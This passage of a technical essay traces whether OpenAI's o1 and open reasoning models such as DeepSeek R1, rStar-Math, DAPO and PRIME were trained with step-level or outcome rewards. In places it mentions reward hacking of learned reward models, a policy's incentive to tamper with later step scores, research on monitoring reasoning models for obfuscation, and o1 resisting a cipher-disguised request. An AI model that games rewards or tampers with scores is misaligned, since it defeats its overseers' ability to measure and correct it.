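A reward model does appear in the post, under the name "learned scoring function", but only for choosing among finished samples. OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States:

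| System | Average number solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one solution | 1.8 | 12% |
| o1, one solution | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1, majority vote among 64 solutions | 12.5 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 solutions by the scoring function | 13.9 | 93% |

The last row uses best-of-N, as Lightman and colleagues did with their PRM in 2023. OpenAI didn't disclose whether the function scored steps or whole solutions, so it could be a PRM, an ORM or something else. It also chose from about 16 times as many solutions as the majority vote, so the ten-point gap between the two isn't a clean measure of the function's quality. The larger gain was in the generator, which the 2023 study had not tried to improve. With a single solution per problem, o1 scored 62 percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

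OpenAI used a learned scoring function again for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training in programming wrote many candidate programs for each of six problems and could submit 50 per problem. OpenAI picked the 50 using the contest's public tests, additional tests written by a model, and the scoring function. These submissions scored 213 points, while candidates picked at random averaged 156. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the three selection methods, so the scoring function's contribution is unknown. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

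In October, three of o1's researchers gave a talk in OpenAI's online forum, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). One of them, Giambattista Parascandolo, traced the project back to experiments with prompts. In 2021 he had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the correct total of 322.

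Prompting of this kind was unreliable, and the models couldn't keep it up for long. They also had little text to learn from, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo said the solution was to "have the model develop its own way of reasoning by doing RL".

An audience member asked whether o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model had focused on mathematics. The speakers replied that o1 was good at many other things, such as physics, coding and the American law school admission test. They didn't confirm that o1 had a reward model or describe one.

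### Process supervision in o1's safety training

OpenAI did apply the term to one part of o1's training, which taught the model safety rules. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), it described the method as "a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision". It works like this:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
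3. Filter these examples with a reward model that can read the rules.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model from step 1 to imitate the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, with the same reward model supplying a reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher for help taking payments that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, concludes that the user is trying to get around the rules, works through the policy on helping with crimes, and refuses.

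The process-based part is presumably the imitation in step 4, since the model learns from whole chains of thought and not only from answers. Uesato and colleagues likewise counted imitating human-written solutions as process supervision. In OpenAI's method, though, no person wrote or marked the reasoning, and OpenAI mentioned no separate scores for individual steps. The method also doesn't withhold outcomes from training, as the tampering argument requires.

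It seems to have worked as safety training. On a set of difficult prompts, including attempts to trick the model, 93.4% of o1-preview's responses were safe, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's, although some of that difference may come from better reasoning in general. But the method can't explain how o1 became good at mathematics, because the model could already reason before the safety training began. The method also seems to conflict with the September announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought".

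### The same people

OpenAI credited 21 people as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research. Four of them, Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Bowen Baker, another of that paper's ten authors, was credited as a contributor. Francis Song, who had worked on DeepMind's 2022 comparison, was also a foundational contributor. Jonathan Uesato, that comparison's first author, had moved to OpenAI too, but worked on o1's preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities.

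Shared authors don't show that o1 grew out of process reward models, because the same argument would slightly favour outcome reward models. OpenAI's 2021 verifier study, which used only outcome labels, had twelve authors, seven of whom also appear in the o1 credits. They include Jerry Tworek, who led the reasoning research overall, and two of the other leaders, Mark Chen and Lukasz Kaiser.

Some of the same people kept working on the same problem. In his July 2023 talk, Lightman said he belonged to a team called MathGen, which was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning. Two years later Alex Wei, a core contributor to o1, told Scientific American that he was on MathGen too. The interview was about the model OpenAI had prepared for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

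Lightman's talk also gives an idea of where the team was stuck in 2023. He was interested in having GPT-4 judge reasoning steps instead of people, but called the results so far inconclusive. When researchers showed an untuned model an obvious mathematical error and asked whether the math was correct, the model often answered yes. Lightman said the important question was how a large model could improve itself, and not only smaller models.

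Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers is one way to solve MathGen's problem. The answer key supplies information the model doesn't have, and nobody has to judge individual steps. If o1 was trained this way, it would solve that problem without applying process supervision, MathGen's best-known method.

### "Bespoke systems"

Lightman has given the closest thing to a direct comparison. In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he said he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and that the team had built various "bespoke systems" for it. Then a model trained with the o1 method scored higher on the mathematics tests than any of those systems.

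The new model's chains of thought also showed backtracking. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, go back and try another approach. Lightman had waited a long time to see this behaviour and had come to doubt that a model that predicts one token at a time would ever produce it.

He didn't name the bespoke systems. The 2023 system, with its separate generator and PRM, is an obvious candidate, but that is an inference. He also didn't rule out that the new method included a PRM, and the interviewers acknowledged that the guests could say only so much in public. Still, Lightman was the first author of the best-known study in favour of process supervision, so he would have had good reason to hint at it if step rewards had been decisive in o1.

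Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a similar account in the same interview. The team had discussed at length how to get models to recognise their mistakes and try different approaches. Eventually they decided to just let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline. Brown said the abilities they wanted then emerged almost by themselves from "such a clean, scalable approach".

Rewards for final answers are enough to explain how backtracking could spread. Suppose a model often makes a mistake early in a certain problem. In half of those attempts it backtracks, and 50% of these reach the right answer. In the other half it continues from the mistake, and 4% of these reach the right answer. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.27. Attempts with backtracking average 0.23 above that, and attempts without it average 0.23 below. Training therefore makes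 backtracking more common, even though nobody has graded the individual steps.

The 2023 PRM would have been poorly suited to training a model to correct its own mistakes. Its step scores were multiplied together, so a single wrong step with a score of 0.05 would keep the whole solution's score at or below 0.05, even if the model later fixed the error. By 2024 OpenAI may well have had a PRM that rewarded corrections, but PRM800K's labels weren't designed to reward this behaviour, which was what convinced Lightman.

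Lightman also remembered a programming problem that o1 was "really insistent" on solving by a strange method. Colleagues who knew competitive programming well tried to work out why. Lightman thought the model probably didn't know the usual method and kept going until it found another, rather than having a stroke of genius. The program worked, but an expert marking each step might have stopped the model early on.

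### Q* and the search hypothesis

Many people outside OpenAI had expected something different. In late 2023 the name of an unreleased OpenAI project, Q*, leaked to the press. The name led to guesses that the project involved search, because Q is the usual symbol in reinforcement learning for the expected result of an action, and A* is a well-known search algorithm.

Nathan Lambert, who later wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published a "Q* Hypothesis" that involved process rewards, and he extended it when o1 came out. He guessed that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step in training, and that a verifier chose among possible next steps when o1 answered a question. He recalled this guess in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects.

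This was a reasonable guess at the time. A search has to score unfinished solutions, which is what PRMs are for, and OpenAI had recently paid for 800,000 step labels to build one. It had also hired Brown, who has said he would have built superhuman poker programs much sooner if he had known how much difference more search would make.

In late 2024 Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter set out the possibilities in a lecture. For *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* they drew on published papers, conversations with experts and rumours from social media, and arrived at four "suspects":

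| Suspect | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those that succeed | Simple, and has worked before | No sign that it teaches planning or correction |
| Process rewards | Use step scores to guide the writing, then train on chains that succeed | Guidance along the way is effective | May not be enough for planning, and the guide has to merge with the generator |
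| Search, as in AlphaZero | Explore many branches, label them by their results, and train both generator and guide | Produced a major success in board games | Complex, and costly to keep many branches open |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, find a correction, and train on both together | Teaches correction, and needs only one model at the end | Complicated training and little evidence |

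All four rely on checking final answers. In the second, step scores only guide the model as it writes a chain of reasoning, and the final answer still determines whether the model learns from that chain. So the disagreement about o1 was over whether step scores helped in addition to answer checking, not whether they replaced it.

The simplest guided search that Rush and Ritter describe is beam search, for which they cite Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar, who argued in the title of a 2024 paper that using more computation at test time "can be more effective than scaling model parameters". Suppose the system keeps four partial solutions and samples four possible next steps for each. A PRM scores the 16 results, and the system keeps the best four and repeats. A 50-step solution then takes 800 sampled steps, the same number as 16 complete solutions. Apart from the extra scoring, beam search therefore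 takes no more computation than best-of-16, and it drops weak solutions sooner.

Monte Carlo tree search, the kind that AlphaZero used for board games, drops branches less strictly. Of the possible next steps, it explores the one with the highest value of

w/N + α√(ln M / N).

N is the number of times the search has tried this step, w is the number of those tries that succeeded, and M is the number of times it has visited the point just before the step. The first term favours steps that have worked, the second favours steps rarely tried, and α sets the balance between them. If one step has succeeded in 48 of 80 tries and another in 10 of 20, then M is 100, and with α = 1 their values are 0.84 and 0.98. The search tries the second step next, even though its success rate is lower.

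The search can test a candidate step by completing the solution from there and checking the answer, as Math-Shepherd did for its labels. With five candidates at each of 200 steps and eight completions per candidate, a single chain of thought would take 8,000 completions. A PRM can replace these completions with a quick estimate, which is why so many people thought o1 must contain one.

Brown himself gave a reason for doubt in the Sequoia interview. He said that tree search had worked well for Go but doesn't work for poker, and that the methods that let earlier programs think for longer all depended on the game. He liked that o1's way of thinking was general.

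### Lambert's change of mind

In his December essay, Lambert set out to argue against his first theory and considered whether OpenAI had used only large-scale reinforcement learning, without step rewards or explicit search.

Lambert began with a graph from the o1 announcement that many people had taken as evidence of search. It shows o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the amount of computation per question. Search would easily explain this, since OpenAI could have explored more branches. But Lambert showed how to draw the same kind of graph for a model that writes one long chain of thought, by sampling many answers to every question, grouping them by length, and calculating each group's accuracy. In the October forum talk, someone had asked how o1 should decide how much computation to spend on a question. The reply was that, for now, "it's up to the model", which fits Lambert's second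 theory better than his first.

He also drew on his experience with Tulu 3, a family of open models, where he and his colleagues had left reinforcement learning running for much longer than was useful. They rewarded only results, yet the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that", sometimes several times in one chain of thought. This is an anecdote about a much weaker model, but it shows that self-checking can appear without step rewards. A tree of reasoning steps also seemed impractical to him for ordinary language, because it isn't clear how a model could reliably produce one step at a time while branching off and getting each step verified.

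Lambert's second theory still involves some judging of reasoning. He supposed that most of o1's training problems had answers that a program could check. When o1 failed on one, he thought, another language model might find the error in its chain of thought and suggest a better next step. He admitted that this is close in spirit to process rewards, but it doesn't require judging every step of every solution. In a footnote, he added that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples, though he doubted that it had used them on a large scale.

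*o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as having learned to search implicitly within its chain of thought, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it works. Rush and Ritter quote an OpenAI researcher recalling that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own chains of thought could do even better than models trained on human-written ones. This is evidence against imitating people, the simplest kind of process supervision, but it isn't evidence for or against scoring the steps that a model writes itself.

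OpenAI's most informative statement is in the introduction to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which shares an author with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues explain there that reinforcement learning looks for the chains of thought most likely to lead the model to "a high reward answer". In this description, the reward depends on the answer, and the chain of thought matters only as a way of reaching it. This is outcome supervision, whether the reward comes from an answer key or from a reward model that judges the answer.

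One sentence about reasoning models in general doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI's later policy of avoiding grades for chains of thought during reinforcement learning also suggests that o1 was trained without process supervision, but it doesn't establish what the company did in 2024. The open models that came after o1 don't establish this either. Raschka points out in *State of LLM reasoning and inference scaling* that DeepSeek listed PRMs and tree search among its "unsuccessful attempts" when it described its R1 model. This shows that a laboratory could build a reasoning model without them, but OpenAI had more step labels than anyone else and more experience using them.

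A reader commenting on Lambert's essay suggested that OpenAI could have used search and a reward model to prepare its training data, then turned the results into ordinary text. Suppose a search tries substitution on an integral, gets a low score, and succeeds with integration by parts. A program could join the two branches into a single chain of thought in which the model tries substitution, writes that this isn't working, and switches to integration by parts. A model trained on many such chains would learn to backtrack while writing one continuous text, with no PRM or search in the finished system. This possibility is the hardest to rule out because, from the outside, such a model would be very difficult to distinguish from one that had learned to backtrack through training that scored only its final answers.

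## Did the open reasoning models use process rewards?

The first openly documented models to match o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi k1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were trained with rewards for their final answers rather than their individual steps. Both appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried process reward models (PRMs) and abandoned them. In the months before, most teams trying to copy o1 had assumed that it needed a PRM, a tree search or both.

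### Copying o1 with trees and step scores

In October 2024, a month after OpenAI announced o1, Wang, Fang and colleagues released *OpenR*, free software for building a similar system. They believed that models such as o1 relied heavily on PRMs and better search. They trained their own PRM on PRM800K, Math-Shepherd's labels and about 150,000 labels that they produced with OmegaPRM's method. Guiding the writing of solutions with PRMs improved performance on MATH-500 by about 10%.

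Wang and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using scores from Math-Shepherd's PRM as the reward for each step. On a single problem, which asks how many whole numbers divide 196, the reward rose steadily and levelled off after about six hours. Across MATH-500, the reward also rose, but it fluctuated. They did not report how much accuracy changed, so the model may have learned to write steps that the PRM scored highly without solving more problems correctly.

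One of their examples suggests that worry is realistic. The three roots of a polynomial f add up to 49, and the question asks for the sum of the roots of f(x + 5). Each root moves down by 5, so the answer is 34. A model wrote that the shift leaves the sum unchanged and answered 49. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored the false claim 0.79 and the wrong answer 0.67, while OpenR's PRM scored them 0.59 and 0.18. A policy trained on Math-Shepherd's scores would have received a good reward for this mistake.

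Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, used step judgements to prepare training data, much as a reader of Lambert's essay suggested OpenAI might have done. Their method had five stages:

1. A 7-billion-parameter model proposes several possible next steps at each point in a solution, which produces a tree. With three proposals at each point and ten steps, the last layer alone would contain 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps.
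2. A reward model judges the steps, and the program drops the weak branches. Math-Shepherd's PRM struggled with difficult problems, so the researchers replaced it with o1-mini.
3. The program follows a path to the right answer, but makes detours into wrong branches. At each wrong step it adds the judge's explanation of the error, and then it goes back.
4. GPT-4o turns the result into smooth text.
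5. The model learns to imitate these texts.

The researchers called this "journey learning". For comparison, they trained the same model on direct solutions from the same trees, without the detours. They ran the experiment on two versions of the model, one first trained on the Abel dataset and the other on correct solutions in PRM800K. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training | Abel version | PRM800K version |
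|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| 327 direct solutions | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| 327 solutions with detours | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| Detours, then preference training on final answers | 47.2% | 44.0% |

In one solution, the trained model made an arithmetic slip and got a = −3.5. It detected that this value contradicted another equation, went back, and corrected the value to −3. Training on 327 examples was enough to teach a fair amount of this behaviour. But both sets of training texts came from trees that o1-mini had judged, so the gain of about eight points comes from including mistakes and corrections and doesn't measure the value of judging steps. GPT-4o and o1-mini, which were much stronger than the model being trained, also helped write the examples.

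The last row adds preference training, in which the model learns to favour solutions with right answers over those with wrong answers. Adding this step raised the number of problems solved by one in one case and by six in the other. Qin and colleagues called this a first exploration, and it gives little evidence of what outcome rewards can do at a larger scale.

The group soon switched to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) recommended it as a cheaper and more reliable source of long reasoning. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1-mini's reasoning, so the group prompted the model to expand its summaries, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the results did better than o1-preview on the AIME competition. Distillation was useful, but it can't show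 how the original model learned to produce its reasoning.

### rStar-Math

The most successful search-based project was *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research Asia. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with a small policy model that proposed steps and a small reward model that scored them. Each step contained an explanation and Python code, and the search kept only steps whose code ran without an error. This check removed some of the bad steps, though a step whose code runs can still be wrong.

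The search gave each step a value. Whenever a path through the tree reached the right answer, every step on it gained one point, and whenever a path reached a wrong answer, every step on it lost one. These values are noisy, because a good step may by chance lie on several failed paths. Guan and colleagues therefore didn't train the reward model to reproduce them. For each point in a solution, they took the two candidate steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest, and trained the model to rank the good ones above the bad ones. For one pair, the penalty is

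−log σ(r_good − r_bad),

where r is the model's score and σ squeezes the difference into the range between 0 and 1. The penalty depends only on which step scores higher and by how much, so the exact values no longer matter. The researchers called the result a process preference model.

For each problem, the policy learned to imitate the two solutions with the highest average step values among those that reached the right answer. The next search then used the improved policy and reward model. Over four rounds, the share of the 747,000 training problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the remaining problems by hand and found that 19 had wrong answers in the answer key.

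| System, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one solution | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained policy, one solution | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| Trained policy, ORM choosing among finished solutions | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained policy, search guided by the process preference model | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| The same search with 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% |

The result in the fourth row is much better than the one in the third, but the rows differ in both the type of reward model and how it was used. The ORM could only choose among complete solutions, while the process preference model also guided the search. The comparison therefore supports combining step scores with search, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

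This was an excellent result for a 7-billion-parameter model, close to o1-mini's 56.7% on AIME. But the policy solved only about a quarter of the AIME problems on its own. Much of the improvement came from the search around the model, whereas o1's largest gain over GPT-4o had been in single solutions. The step scores were used to select texts to imitate and to guide the search, but never as rewards in reinforcement learning. Both uses exploit a reward model's mistakes less than reinforcement learning does.

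### DeepSeekMath and GRPO

DeepSeek's researchers knew process reward models well. Peiyi Wang, the first author of Math-Shepherd, later became a core contributor to R1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which appeared almost a year before R1, compared step rewards with outcome rewards and introduced the reinforcement learning method that R1 and many later models used.

The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether a solution did better or worse than expected. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. This network is often about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end, because it must predict from every token how the solution will turn out.

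GRPO replaces the second network with an average. The policy writes a group of G solutions to the same question, and each solution's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where r_i is the solution's reward and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that two of eight solutions are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Success on a question that the model usually fails therefore counts for more than success on an easy one. If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, the group teaches the model nothing.

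In the outcome version of GRPO, every token in a solution receives the solution's advantage. The process version uses a PRM to score the end of each step. It normalises all the step scores in the group in the same way and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards.

If a solution has three steps with normalised scores of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, tokens in the third step get 0.3, those in the second get −0.9, and those in the first get −0.4. The first step scored above average, yet training makes it less likely because a bad step followed it. This is normal in reinforcement learning, and it makes sense if the first step led to the second. But, as in the MONA experiment, it leaves the model with an incentive to tamper with later scores.

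DeepSeek's researchers tested both versions on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the process version did better on both GSM8K and MATH. They plotted the two as curves over the course of training but gave no figures for the gap, so the result is evidence that the process version is better, but not of how much better. They trained the reward models on labels they had made with Math-Shepherd's procedure, which derives every label from final answers. The experiment therefore compares a detailed reward with a coarse one, and neither includes human judgements of individual steps.

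With GRPO, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The researchers found that training raised the accuracy of majority voting but not the share of problems for which at least one of many samples was right. They concluded that the model had become more likely to give right answers it could already reach, and hadn't gained new fundamental abilities.

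They were still optimistic about process rewards, and named better PRMs as one of three important directions for reward models. But they doubted the labels, writing that even PRM800K contained about 20% incorrect annotations. They also found that a reward model went out of date as the policy changed, and experimented with retraining it on the policy's latest solutions. DeepSeek later cited both problems among its reasons for abandoning PRMs.

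### How DeepSeek rewarded R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The researchers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

The reward for each solution was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

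reward = accuracy reward + format reward.

For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place such as a box. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model received the format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

At every training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps this comes to about 5.3 million solutions, and no person or model judged their reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems that it solved with a single solution rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting among 16 solutions raised it to 86.7%. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1 with a single solution. (The first version of the R1 report, from January 2025, gave 71.0% for R1-Zero. The higher figure is from the revised text,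 which the journal *Nature* published that September.)

R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version stopped, wrote "wait" three times, called this an "aha moment", and started again from the first line. Its use of "wait" in such passages rose suddenly during training. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of this behavior, which makes R1-Zero the clearest public evidence that training with outcome rewards can lead a model to backtrack.

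V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of the behaviour may therefore have been present before reinforcement learning made it common. This doesn't weaken the case that step rewards are unnecessary, but it would be too strong to say that reinforcement learning created the behaviour from scratch.

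R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built the second model, R1, to fix this and trained it in several stages. The table shows the AIME 2024 score after each stage.

| Version | Training at this stage | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (for comparison) | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Imitating a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% |
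| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Imitating selected solutions and general writing | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% |

DeepSeek used learned reward models only in the last stage of R1's training, for general requests such as writing, where no program can check the result. One model scored helpfulness from the final response alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Another scored safety from both the reasoning and the response. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. Some rewards therefore applied directly to R1's chain of thought, but none depended on whether a step was correct.

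DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

### Why DeepSeek gave up PRMs and tree search

DeepSeek listed process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search as attempts that had failed early in R1's development. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how well-known research projects unfolded, includes both failures in its history of R1. DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

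1. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. A line of algebra is an obvious unit, but a plan for a program or an argument about biology has no obvious one.
2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and people can't label steps in sufficient numbers.
3. A PRM that supplies rewards leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the policy takes more computation and complicates the training.

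Only the first two objections are specific to judging steps. The third applies equally to a learned model that scores whole solutions, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based". DeepSeek's main choice was between a learned judge and a fixed rule, and it had a reliable rule for final answers in mathematics but not for intermediate steps.

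DeepSeek published no measurements from its PRM experiments, so outsiders can't tell how large the PRM was, what labels it was trained on or how badly it performed. DeepSeek's verdict was milder than many later summaries suggest. It acknowledged that PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions and can help guide a search, but concluded that these advantages didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failures didn't prove the methods incapable of producing good reasoning models.

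DeepSeek had different problems with tree search. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could expand from each point, and the model then tended to get stuck with mediocre solutions. The model that scored partial solutions was also hard to train, and without reliable scores DeepSeek couldn't repeat the cycle of search and training that had improved AlphaZero.

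rStar-Math, which appeared in the same month, did get such a cycle going. With the policy held fixed, its reward model improved in every round, and the accuracy of the guided search on MATH-500 went from 75.2% to 87.0%. The two results are compatible. Microsoft's researchers worked only on mathematics, had code to screen each step, and used a small model for which a very large number of searches was affordable. DeepSeek wanted a general method for a model almost a hundred times as large.

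DeepSeek also showed that a small model could do as well without the search. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Guan and colleagues had started from, to imitate R1's solutions. The trained model solved 55.5% of the AIME problems with a single solution each, slightly more than rStar-Math solved with 64. The comparison favours DeepSeek, because its small model learned from a far stronger one, while rStar-Math improved mostly by learning from its own solutions. Still, imitating R1 was a much easier way to get a good small model.

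The R1 report credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with jointly demonstrating that outcome-based reinforcement learning leads to long chains of thought, and with creating R1-Zero. Wang, who had led the work on the best-known method for labelling steps automatically, therefore helped to show that a reasoning model could be trained without step labels. Lightman had similarly worked on process supervision before helping to build o1.

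### Kimi k1.5 and an open reproduction

Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* the same week DeepSeek published R1, and had independently developed a similar training method. *Kimi k1.5* reports 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on MATH-500 without tree search, a value network or a process reward model. Training rewarded correct answers and working code, and penalized solutions that were longer than necessary.

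Moonshot did use a learned model to check some mathematical answers, because a program may not recognise that two formulas written differently are equal. The model compared the final answer with a reference answer and didn't grade the steps that led there. A version that gave a score immediately judged such answers correctly about 84% of the time, and one that first wrote out its reasoning reached about 98%.

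In the Kimi report, Moonshot's researchers also suggested a reason not to reward individual steps, even if the judge is perfect. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would favour a correct step over a flawed one, so training would discourage the flawed step. But a model can get valuable practice from taking the flawed step, noticing the error and recovering. The researchers offered this hypothesis as a reason for leaving out the value network, and they didn't test it in isolation. It applies to any reward that marks down a step because it is wrong or unpromising.

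Neither company released everything that others would need to repeat its training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University did so with *DAPO*, publishing their code and data. They started from a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rewarded only the final answer, apart from a penalty for excessive length. Ordinary GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024. They then added their changes one at a time:

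| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring solutions that were cut off for length | 36% |
| + letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + giving every token equal weight, in long and short solutions alike | 42% |
| + skipping questions with all right or all wrong answers | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% by applying its own method to the same Qwen model. The largest improvement in the table came from the last change, which keeps a question only if at least one of the sampled solutions is right and at least one is wrong, because GRPO gets no training signal from the other groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses the same rule. It also drops the format reward, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration, and rewards only correctness.

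The DAPO results show how much the details of training can change a score. Two groups could run "GRPO with outcome rewards" on the same model and differ by 20 points. So if adding a process reward to a weak version of outcome training raises the score by a few points, that is poor evidence that a lack of step scores was holding the training back.

### PRIME and step rewards without step labels

The most important counterexample to DeepSeek's verdict appeared within weeks. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presented PRIME, a method that rewards every token during reinforcement learning but needs no step labels. Its reward model is trained only on whether whole solutions are right or wrong, but is built so that it also produces a score for each token.

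PRIME uses two copies of a language model. One, π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π_φ, learns. The score of a whole solution y to a problem x is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two copies give it:

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Training adjusts π_φ so that right solutions score high and wrong ones score low, with the same kind of penalty that an ordinary ORM uses.

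The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the score splits into one part per token:

r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Adding up the parts for the tokens in a step gives a reward for the step.

If the fixed copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the trained copy gives it 0.3, the token's reward with β = 1 is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the trained copy gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is log 0.5, or about −0.69. No label refers to this token. But if the halving mistake in the algebra problem at the beginning usually leads to wrong answers, the easiest way to lower the score of those solutions is to make the mistake's tokens less probable under π_φ.

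This design answers much of DeepSeek's third objection. The reward model can start as a copy of the initial policy, so it needs no separate training stage. After each batch, it also learns from the policy's newest solutions, using outcome labels that the answer checker has already supplied. Unlike an ordinary PRM, PRIME doesn't require anyone to define steps or judge whether they are correct, because it gives a reward for every token.

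Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the token rewards added to the ordinary outcome reward, and compared it with the same training on the outcome reward alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. This is a real improvement, especially in speed, but it is small compared with the overall gain from reinforcement learning, which improved the finished model by about 15 percentage points on average over the version that had only imitated solutions.

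More recently, *GRPO-VPS* (2026) added a step signal to GRPO based on how the policy's own beliefs change as it reasons. On Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it produced higher average accuracy and shorter solutions than ordinary GRPO and its recent variants. It also did better than training with a separate PRM from the Skywork project.

Both results show that step-level rewards can work in reinforcement learning, contrary to the strongest reading of DeepSeek's report. But both experiments used small models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, in which Wu and colleagues found memorised test problems and gains from random rewards. Neither experiment tested whether the advantage holds at R1's scale. With enough solutions per question, an outcome reward may supply the same information about which steps help, and a faster start would then matter less.

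PRIME also has little to do with the original reasons for process supervision. Like Monte Carlo labels, its token rewards reflect only whether a piece of text makes a correct answer more likely. They help with credit assignment but involve no human judgement of the reasoning.

### What later open models disclose

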